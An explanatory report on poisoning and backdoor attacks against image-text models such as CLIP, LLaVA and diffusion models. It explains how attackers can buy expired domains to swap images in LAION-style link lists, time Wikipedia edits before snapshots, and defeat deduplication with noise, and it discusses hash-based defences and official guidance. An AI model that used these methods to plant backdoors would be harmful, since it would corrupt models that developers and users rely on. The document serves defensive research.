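# Backdoors and Poisoning in the Training Data of Image-Text Models

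## How do image-text models learn from web data, and what is a poisoning attack?

Image-text models are machine-learning systems that connect pictures with language. Some match images to written descriptions, some answer questions about an image, and some generate a new image from a written request. Developers usually train them on images paired with text. Much of this data comes from the open web, and often no one checks the captions before a model learns from them. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this lack of checking by adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

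The systems at risk fall into three families. A CLIP-style model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them. A vision-language assistant is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A text-to-image model, usually a diffusion model, generates an image from a written prompt. Each family is trained to minimise a different loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is, and the loss determines what the model can learn from a bad example.

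### Matching captions to images

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and the names of Wikipedia articles, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Because they searched the text, a pair could be included even if its image didn't show what the text described.

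Training works on batches. CLIP's encoders turn every image and every text in a batch into an embedding of length one, and the dot product of two embeddings then measures how similar they are. A batch of N pairs gives N × N possible combinations, of which only N are real. The loss falls when the real combinations become more similar and the others less so. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it in this form:

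$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here x_i is the embedding of image i and y_i is the embedding of its text. The inner fraction on the left is the probability of picking the correct caption for image i out of all the captions in the batch. The inner fraction on the right is the probability of picking the correct image for caption i out of all the images in the batch. t is a learned multiplier that sharpens the probabilities. In CLIP, it starts at about 14 and is capped at 100.

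A made-up batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose the two encoders currently give these similarities:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a bus at a stop" | "a loaf of bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| photo of a bus | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| photo of a loaf | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With t = 10, the dog photo's row becomes e⁵, e¹ and e², or 148.4, 2.7 and 7.4, so the right caption has a probability of 148.4/158.5, or 0.94. The right captions for the bus and loaf photos have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.79. In the columns, the probabilities of matching the three captions to their own photos are 0.96, 0.91 and 0.58. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, about 0.19. The bread caption has the lowest probability because it lies too close to the dog and bus photos, and the next training step will push it away from them.

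If someone replaces the bread caption with a second copy of "a bus at a stop", the third column becomes 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, and the loss jumps to about 0.85, because the formula still counts the loaf and the bus caption as a true pair. Training lowers the loss again by drawing those two embeddings together and pushing the real bus photo away from the copied caption. The formula does not check whether the caption is true. *Generative Models*, a 2026 overview, describes the loss as relying solely on which text arrived with which image. Honest data can also violate the assumption that only images and texts that arrived together match, since two unrelated web pages in one batch may both show buses. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption "noisy and imperfect". Their variant, the sigmoid loss, scores every image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch, but it takes its labels from the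 same pairing.

After training, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it never saw a labelled dataset. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category (the default of Radford and colleagues is "A photo of a {label}."), the text encoder embeds each sentence, and the probability that image x belongs to category k out of K is

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{t\,x\cdot y_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{t\,x\cdot y_l}}$$

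This is the image-to-caption half of the training loss with category sentences in place of the batch's captions. The dog row of the table is in effect already a zero-shot classification, with 0.936 for dog, 0.047 for bread and 0.017 for bus. Radford and colleagues similarly describe each full-scale training step as practice on a throwaway dataset with one example per class and 32,768 classes, which was their batch size. Their best model correctly classified 76.2% of test images on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. Models with the sigmoid loss typically use the same formula for classification, with a learned offset in the score, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes.

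A CLIP-style model has no fixed list of classes and no separate classifier to inspect, so an attacker who moves a photo's embedding towards sentences about buses changes the photo's class for every user who lists "bus" among the options. Many developers also use the image encoder alone and feed its embeddings into their own classifier or larger system.

### Predicting the next word of an answer

Vision-language assistants are examples of these larger systems. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to an open language model, Vicuna, through a small trainable matrix. The encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. The matrix converts each vector to the size of a word embedding, and the language model reads the results like extra words alongside the question.

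LLaVA learns as language models generally do, by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or a piece of one). Given an image V and a question Q, the model assigns a probability to each word of the reference answer, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

$$p(A\mid V,Q)=\prod_{i}p(a_i\mid V,Q,a_{<i})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. If the reference answer is "a red bus" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. Only the answer's words count towards the loss, while the image and the question serve as context. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) includes the question's words in the loss too, because a model trained to predict only the answers can learn to guess from the wording and ignore the picture. LLaVA's answer-only loss remains the basic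 method.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they updated only the matrix, using 595,000 web images from a collection called Conceptual Captions. They asked the model for a short description of each image and used the image's original caption as the reference answer. In the second stage, called visual instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of images with questions and answers. GPT-4 helped write those answers without access to the images, using human captions and lists of the objects in each picture with their positions. A false caption could therefore become a training target word for word in the first stage, and its false claim could be repeated in a fluent, detailed answer in the second.

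CLIP's encoder was frozen, meaning that training never changed it. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these assistants, still describes freezing as common practice. Freezing limits an attacker who poisons the instruction data, because the poison can only attach new behaviour to image features that the encoder already picks up. But if the encoder learned something harmful during its own training on web pairs, the assistant inherits it, and clean instruction data does not correct the encoder.

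### Predicting noise under a caption

Text-to-image models learn by cleaning up damaged pictures. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first compress an image into a smaller array of numbers, its latent representation z. At each training step they draw a random noise pattern ε and a random noise level t, mix the two into z to get a noisy version z_t, and train a network to work out which noise went in:

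$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The network is ε_θ, y is the caption, and τ_θ is a text encoder that turns the caption into vectors. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over many images, captions, noise patterns and noise levels. The network uses the caption through cross-attention. At several layers, it computes a weight for every word at each location in the noisy image and feeds the weighted mix into that location. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise, using the user's prompt as the caption, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey, presents the same noise-prediction loss as standard.

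When a training image has little noise, the network can recover most of the original from the image itself. Under heavy noise the outlines are gone, and the caption is the best remaining clue to what the image showed. The network thus learns which shapes and colours usually accompany which words. If enough pictures of cats carry captions about dogs, the network learns to associate "dog" with cats, and a user who later types "dog" gets a picture of a cat.

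### What counts as poisoning

Carlini and Terzis (2021) describe their paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, as the first study of these attacks on models like CLIP. In their definition, an attacker adds a poison set P to a victim's training set X, and the victim unknowingly trains on both. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also counts changes to existing examples as poisoning. Someone who adds fifty photos of lemons with captions about limes to a public image collection has committed data poisoning, whatever the effect on the model. Some poisoning aims only to make a model worse overall. The attacks on image-text models discussed here aim to cause one chosen error without affecting the model's other behavior, which makes them harder to notice.

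Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one input or one concept, without needing a trigger. After such an attack, a CLIP-style model might label one photograph of a dog "basketball" but still recognise other dogs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a special sticker, which was the trigger. Other triggers can be worn, and NIST lists sunglasses and earrings that researchers used against face recognition. *BackdoorVLM* tests assistants with triggers in the image, the question, or both. The attacker usually fixes the hidden output before training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a more flexible attack on vision-language models, in which the attacker poisons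 the data once and can later construct a new trigger for any caption they want.

Poisoned pairs also differ in whether the text appears to match the image. In a dirty-label poison it visibly does not, as with the loaf captioned as a bus. In a clean-label poison, the text matches what a person sees, such as a photo of a bus captioned as a bus, but the attacker has changed the pixels slightly so that an encoder represents the image as something else. NIST uses "clean-label" a little differently, for attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the labels. That meaning suits datasets labeled by paid annotators, but on the web the attacker may well write the caption and choose a truthful one only to get past inspection.

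The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Carlini and Terzis's settings included 3 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million (0.0001%) and 300 in the same dataset (0.01%). The rate means little without the number of poisoned examples, which depends on the size of the dataset. At 0.01%, an attacker would need to poison 40,000 of CLIP's 400 million pairs. *BackdoorVLM* uses rates of up to 5% when it fine-tunes assistants, but 5% of an instruction set the size of LLaVA's would be only 7,900 examples.

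Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 90 of 100 test images with the trigger produce the attacker's label, the rate is 90%. Not all papers count attempts the same way. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured how many misread the chosen image, so 8 failures would be 25%. A rate across models for one image is a different finding from a rate across images for one model. Either rate needs to be compared with a clean model's, because a clean model will sometimes produce the attacker's label by accident. Researchers also need to check that the poisoned model still works normally on ordinary inputs.

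People often confuse poisoning with adversarial images, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make a trained model err. NIST separates the two by timing. Poisoning happens during training, while adversarial images (an "evasion" attack) are used after deployment. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker must poison the training data and later present the trigger to the model. Retraining without the poisoned examples removes the backdoor, but even a model trained on clean data remains vulnerable to adversarial images. Slightly altered pixels don't show which attack was used, because clean-label poisoning also alters pixels, but in training images.

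### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker controls only images, such as a photographer whose pictures end up in a dataset with captions written by someone else or generated by software. This attacker would naturally use clean-label poison. A stronger attacker controls both the image and its caption, like anyone who publishes both on a web page. Carlini and Terzis assume only this much control, as does *CBV* (2026), which studies clean-label backdoors in vision-language models. Its attacker uploads a poisoned dataset to a public repository without knowing the victim's architecture or training procedure. These attackers are all data-only, meaning they can change training examples but nothing else.

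A more powerful attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model. A dishonest firm can alter the loss, the code or the order of the examples, as well as the data. The most powerful attacker supplies the released model file, and can train for as long as necessary, edit the weights directly, test the backdoor and publish only a version in which it works. The victim's own training can't interfere with the backdoor unless the victim fine-tunes the file later. Even then the backdoor may survive, as Gu and colleagues found when they retrained their sign classifier for a new task. Both the person who runs the training and the person who releases the file are called training-control attackers.

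OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so an attacker who can only post pictures may still have an exact copy of the encoder inside someone else's assistant, and can take as long as they need to design images that target it.

These differences affect how to interpret an experiment. If an experiment plants a backdoor by adding a loss term that directly rewards the attacker's output whenever the trigger appears, it is good evidence about the danger of downloading models from strangers. It provides very little evidence about poisoned web pages, because a web attacker cannot change the loss and must rely on the victim's ordinary training to produce the intended association, which it may not do. Carlini and Terzis point out that a CLIP-style model can fit a false pair by moving the image's embedding, the text's embedding, or each a little, and only the first helps an attacker who wants the image misread.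 An attacker who controlled training could freeze the text encoder so that only the image's embedding could move. The web attacker must also get past the victim's filters, work with a tiny share of an enormous dataset, and do so without a trial run on the real model.

The reverse does hold, because an attacker who controls training also controls the data and can do anything a data-only attacker can. Data-only results are therefore the ones relevant to web data, but they assume different amounts of control over the dataset. The attacker in *CBV* never touches the training run, but the victim has to download a dataset the attacker assembled, so the attacker chooses the poison rate. A rate of several per cent is easy to arrange in such a dataset, but in a crawl of 400 million pairs, even 1% would require 4 million poisoned pairs.

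## How can poisoned images reach a training set?

An attacker who posts poisoned pairs on a new website can't be sure that a crawler will visit it or that the pairs will pass the curator's filters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can avoid both uncertainties by buying web addresses that are already in a dataset and putting poisoned images there. This is possible because the largest public image-text datasets are lists of web addresses that anyone can read, and some of those addresses are for sale.

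### Why the datasets are lists of links

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, publishes several of the largest lists. Each entry pairs the web address of an image with its alt text, the description that web authors attach to pictures. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the lists as indexes to the internet. LAION downloaded the pictures once, used CLIP embeddings to score how well each one matched its text, and then discarded them. Researchers who want the images have to download them from the original websites, and LAION suggests a free tool for this, img2dataset.

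Dataset publishers release links instead of images partly to save storage, since the images behind LAION's list of five billion entries would fill several hundred terabytes. They also do it for copyright and privacy reasons, because a list of links doesn't include anyone's photographs.

The caption therefore stays fixed in the list, while the image is whatever the website's server sends on the day of the download. Two people who download the images from the same list a year apart can get different pictures under the same caption. LAION's matching scores don't help the second person, because LAION computed them from the pictures it downloaded.

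Anyone, including an attacker, can also look up the web address and caption of every entry in LAION's datasets. OpenAI never published the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, so outsiders can't look up which websites they came from.

### Buying the address behind an image

Carlini and colleagues call their attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. The attack exploits expired domains. A domain's holder must pay to renew it, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. The new owner's server then receives every request for the images that used to be there and can return any file the owner chooses.

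The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase includes the replacement images. But the attack doesn't affect earlier copies, and the attacker can't edit captions or add entries to the list.

To find out how many images were exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that squatters held. From these, they calculated the share of each dataset an attacker could buy for $1,000, starting with the domains that hosted the most images per dollar. The last column of the table is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

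| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
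| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The three oldest datasets, which pair photographs of faces with names, have the largest shares of images on expired domains. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they collected first had lapsed before they finished.

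A much smaller budget would also have worked. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Carlini and Terzis poisoned the same share of a much smaller dataset, 300 of 3 million pairs. The shares in the table date from 2022, and the same lists are probably more exposed now because domains keep lapsing.

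Buying expired domains can poison a training set only if people still download the listed images. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests for a year from August 2022. They received about 15 million requests a month, including visits from ordinary web crawlers and other internet users. To isolate the dataset downloads, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these two rules reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

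Even after such strict filtering, the researchers found more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. LAION-400M had at least ten of these a month. People rarely downloaded the billion-image lists whole, but they downloaded smaller datasets drawn from them, so a poisoned image in a big list could also end up in the smaller datasets. The researchers poisoned nothing, and their servers answered every image request with "not found".

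### Training on swapped images

An attacker who controls only the images can still mislabel them. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a photo of a dog as an apple. The attacker can't change the captions, but the published list already contains many with the word "apple", and the attacker can look up which of them belong to images on domains for sale. If those domains all serve the dog photo, anyone who downloads the dataset gets that photo paired with "apple" captions, which is dirty-label poisoning.

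Carlini and colleagues tested this on the full LAION-400M dataset, using ten ImageNet classes as target labels. For each class, they found 1,000 entries whose captions contained the label and whose images were hosted on domains that could be bought for at most $1,000 in total. In their own copy of the dataset, they then replaced each class's 1,000 images with a single unrelated image. Poisoning one class therefore changed 0.00025% of the data.

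They also targeted the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a list of unsafe concepts and blocks the picture if the similarity passes a threshold. The researchers chose ten harmless images and swapped each one into 1,000 entries marked as unsafe in LAION's metadata.

Training CLIP is expensive, so they trained a single model on all twenty attacks at once, using OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP. The attacks swapped about 20,000 images in total (0.005% of the training set). The model gave six of the ten images the attacker's label. For the safety filter, they report a success rate "above 90%" in the main text and 90% in the appendix, which would be nine of ten images.

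This is the best evidence that split-view poisoning can change a model, but it is limited. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, even if one treats ten targets in the same training run as independent. Each attack also used 1,000 copies of one file, so a developer who removes duplicate images before training would keep only one. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work with 1,000 slightly different versions. It does show that an attacker can succeed without writing any captions, on a dataset more than 100 times the size of the one Carlini and Terzis used.

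### Has anyone done this?

This attack had been possible for years, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had carried it out. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images.

They started with Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files. Among domains hosting more than ten images, one fitted the pattern, since a squatter had bought it and answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files turned up two more domains, but in both cases the registration had lapsed, the owner was the same, and the images had been re-encoded.

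LAION-400M was harder to search, because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers compared CLIP embeddings from the release in November 2021 with embeddings from their own downloads in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images, about 45% of the dataset, differed noticeably from the originals. They looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found domains still held by their original owners, domains for sale and removed content, but nothing malicious.

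The search found no attack, but it could have missed one. It covered two datasets up to August 2022 and, for LAION-400M, only a sample of the changed domains. The embedding comparison would have missed pictures altered so slightly that their embeddings barely changed. The method also depends on a domain having been sold, so it would miss someone who poisons pictures on a site they have always owned, as artists do to deter scraping.

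Reports of deliberate manipulation since then concern text. The trade publication ExecutiveGov cites a study of the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. ExecutiveGov also cites follow-up research that found popular chatbots citing domains linked to the network. Chatbots can cite sites they find through live search, so these citations don't prove that anyone poisoned their training data.

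### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from copies of a site made at regular intervals. English Wikipedia takes a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and developers train on the snapshot rather than the live site. Editors soon undo most vandalism, but a malicious edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in the snapshot. The program works through the articles in order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From the timing errors and reversion times, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages, with a median of 8.2%. They did not test this with real edits, and they expect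 that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below those figures. The attack mainly threatens language models, although several image-text lists also link to images from Wikipedia articles.

### Hashes, delays and their cost

Cryptographic hashes offer a simple remedy for split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file's exact bytes. If the curator publishes each image's hash along with its address, users can recompute the hash after downloading and discard any file that doesn't match. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, a standard hash function.

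The remedy for frontrunning is to lengthen the time a bad edit has to survive. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles from an attacker who doesn't keep repeating the edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure stops an edit that looks legitimate to a human reader.

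Checking hashes discards many harmless images because websites often recompress or resize images or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files from 2018. Requiring exact matches would have removed two-thirds of the dataset, almost all of it because of harmless edits and dead links.

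A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But attackers can craft a poisoned image to match a chosen perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't count it as a defence. They leave open how to accept harmless changes while rejecting malicious ones. Judging each image by its content, rather than by whether it has changed, has its own difficulties.

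The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no flaw in established security mechanisms. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack depends on missing protection, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it. They compared the situation with SQL injection, an attack on databases that still works wherever programmers haven't applied its complete and well-known fix. The comparison seems fair, except that people don't lose two-thirds of their data by applying the fix for SQL injection.

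### Who checks the hashes now?

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three lists in LAION-5B. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The researchers also added a feature for checking hashes during download to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

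Published hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked any. Some new datasets also did not follow the advice. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out in 2023, after the researchers had made the attack public, but had no image hashes. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains.

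LAION computed image hashes in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' study, and later used them to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse images. A researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported such links in LAION-5B in December 2023, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION then compared the hashes with lists of known abuse material from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION (2024) released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with 5.5 billion pairs. Anyone who wants it now has to state an affiliation and accept conditions.

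LAION says the hashes also keep any unknown image out when someone rebuilds the dataset from its links. That is true only for users who check the hashes and discard the images that fail. A matching hash also shows only that an image is the same file that was originally hashed. LAION-5B draws on web crawls up to September 2022, so if LAION computed its hashes from fresh downloads some months later, an image swapped between the crawl and the download would have a valid hash.

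According to a copy of its documentation on GitHub, the download tool img2dataset computes and stores a SHA-256 hash for every image by default, but compares it with a published hash only if the user turns on a separate setting. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded on 29 April 2025 that the code had last changed on 7 August 2024. A researcher who downloads an old list with the default settings therefore probably still gets whatever the servers send.

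### Uploaded datasets and shared models

Buying domains suits an attacker who wants to poison an existing list. Someone who breaks into a live website or tampers with an unencrypted download can also swap images, and hashes would catch those swaps too. Hashes don't help when attackers publish their own pages, because they control both image and caption from the start, and a curator who crawls those pages will compute a valid hash of the poisoned file. This method is less certain to work than split-view poisoning, since the crawler may never visit the pages and filters may remove the pairs.

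An attacker can more easily upload a finished fine-tuning dataset to a public repository, as the attacker in *CBV* does, or share a trained model. Neither method requires getting images into anyone else's list, and a hash confirms only that the victim received the file the attacker intended. The victim has to decide whether to trust the uploader, and a developer who builds on a shared model inherits the effects of whatever data its makers used.

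### Official guidance and law

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes both split-view and frontrunning poisoning as viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data. It repeats Carlini and colleagues' figures, including the $60 and the 6.5%, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

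They advise curators to publish a hash of all raw data, download the data again periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. They advise users to check the hashes and discard files that fail, and sites like Wikipedia to randomise their snapshots or freeze edits long enough for review. The agencies still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening twice a month at known times, which suggests that Wikipedia hadn't adopted either remedy.

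For web crawls with no trusted original, the agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, as Carlini and colleagues had also proposed. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule would also discard honest photos that appear on only one. The agencies advise organisations without the resources to vet such data not to use it until some sort of trust infrastructure exists. They also want the makers of shared models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, though this can't cover undiscovered poison. These are only recommendations, and the agencies concede that filtering malicious data at web scale remains a best-effort exercise.

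The European Union's AI Act requires protection against poisoning, but only for AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 15(5), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires technical measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and on pre-trained components. The passage doesn't specify any technique, and because it covers high-risk systems, it doesn't by itself require the publisher of a list of links to provide hashes.

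The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, shows a separate start date for the sections on high-risk systems, which include Article 15. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

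## How can a few mislabelled pairs make CLIP misread one image?

To make a model misread one image, an attacker picks the image and a wrong label, collects captions that fit the label, and adds the image to the training data once with each caption. If the image shows a dog and the label is "basketball", the attacker might pair the photo with one caption about a child playing with a basketball and another about a dunk. The method is simple, and Carlini and Terzis wrote in 2021 that it required no new technical ideas.

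The simplest way for an attacker to get captions is to search the training set for the label word. Some results fit badly, such as a caption about a basketball hoop on a country house, but most are good enough. Carlini and Terzis also tried the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification. Using these templates assumes that the attacker knows how the victim will classify images.

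The model only has to memorise the poisoned pairs, because they contain the same photo that the attacker later wants it to misread. Developers often delete exact duplicates before training, but Carlini and Terzis say that adding slight random noise to each copy gets around this without weakening the attack.

### Why the captions have to vary

An ordinary classifier has fixed labels, so if a training example labels a dog photo "basketball", the model can fit that example only by changing how it treats the photo. If the same photo is paired with a caption about basketball, a CLIP-style model can instead move the caption's embedding toward the photo's. The attacker then gains nothing, because the photo's embedding stays near those of other dog photos.

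A made-up example in two dimensions shows why several captions help the attacker. Suppose the photo's embedding points at 0° and a basketball caption's at 90°, so that their similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is zero. With one poisoned pair, training can turn either embedding by 90° with the same result. Now suppose the attacker uses three captions, at 80°, 90° and 100°. Turning the photo by 90° gives it a similarity of at least 0.98 with all three, while turning the captions instead takes three turns totalling 270°. Correctly matched pairs also keep the captions from moving, because real basketball photos come with similar sentences and the loss on those pairs rises if the sentences' embeddings drift away. Carlini and Terzis likewise argue that the model could change every caption's embedding, but that changing the image's is simpler.

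### What three pairs did

They tested the attack on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. For each attack they picked a random target image and a random wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. To measure the success rate, they trained 32 CLIP models from scratch for 30 epochs (passes through the data), each with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a fairly small network.

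Poisoning three of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions (0.0001%) made the model give the attacker's label 40% of the time. Training ran for 30 epochs, so the model saw each poisoned pair 30 times. In YFCC, poisoning 15 pairs, the same fraction, succeeded 20% of the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly worse at ordinary zero-shot classification.

Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison. That is a generous reading of these two figures, since the attack on the larger dataset used five times as many poisoned pairs and succeeded half as often. But the gap may be partly noise. If each figure rests on 32 trials, the true rates could be anywhere from about 25% to 60% for Conceptual Captions and from about 8% to 36% for YFCC. Both figures are far above the one in a thousand that a random guess among the classes would give.

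Zero-shot classification uses both encoders, so a successful attack on it doesn't prove that the photo's embedding moved. A linear probe is a better check because it leaves out the text encoder. The researchers used the poisoned image encoder to compute embeddings for 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, then trained a simple classifier on them. The probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was, which is good evidence that the poison had changed the image encoder, as the attacker wanted. A developer who downloads only the image encoder and trains a classifier on clean data therefore inherits the error, even though the attacker knows nothing about that classifier.

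These tests used the poisoned photo itself, so they don't show whether the model would also misread a photo of the same dog from another angle. This matters to an attacker who wants a physical object misread.

### From one photo to a whole class

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023) studies attacks on whole classes, in image search instead of classification. A search engine built on CLIP embeds the user's query and returns the images with the nearest embeddings. The attacker wants queries about sheep to return aeroplanes, but can change only the training data and doesn't know the model's architecture.

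In this attack, the victim fine-tunes OpenAI's released CLIP for ten epochs on a small captioned dataset, either Flickr-PASCAL (about 161,000 pairs) or COCO (about 600,000). The attack uses 125 poisoned pairs in Flickr-PASCAL, a rate of 0.08%, and 1,420 in COCO, or 0.24%. These rates are 800 and 2,400 times the one-in-a-million rate in Carlini and Terzis.

In one attack, the attacker pairs many sheep captions with a single aeroplane photo. In another, the attacker pairs sheep captions with many aeroplane photos, and the test uses captions and photos the model has never seen. On COCO, the attacker redirects boat captions to dog photos. The table shows how often a target image appeared in the top ten results and the average position of the highest-ranked target image. The baseline is a search with randomly chosen captions.

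| Attack | Dataset | Target in top ten, baseline | Target in top ten, after poisoning | Best position, baseline | Best position, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target image | Flickr-PASCAL | 3.2% | 96.8% | 79 | 2.2 |
| One target image | COCO | 3.6% | 78.4% | 154 | 12.7 |
| Whole target class | Flickr-PASCAL | 20.0% | 93.6% | 51 | 2.2 |
| Whole target class | COCO | 11.6% | 51.6% | 123 | 15.3 |

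The whole-class result can't come from memorising one file, because the test photos were new. But the wrong pictures mostly appear below the top result. In the whole-class attack on Flickr-PASCAL, an aeroplane came first for 28% of the sheep captions. On COCO, a dog came first slightly less often than in the baseline.

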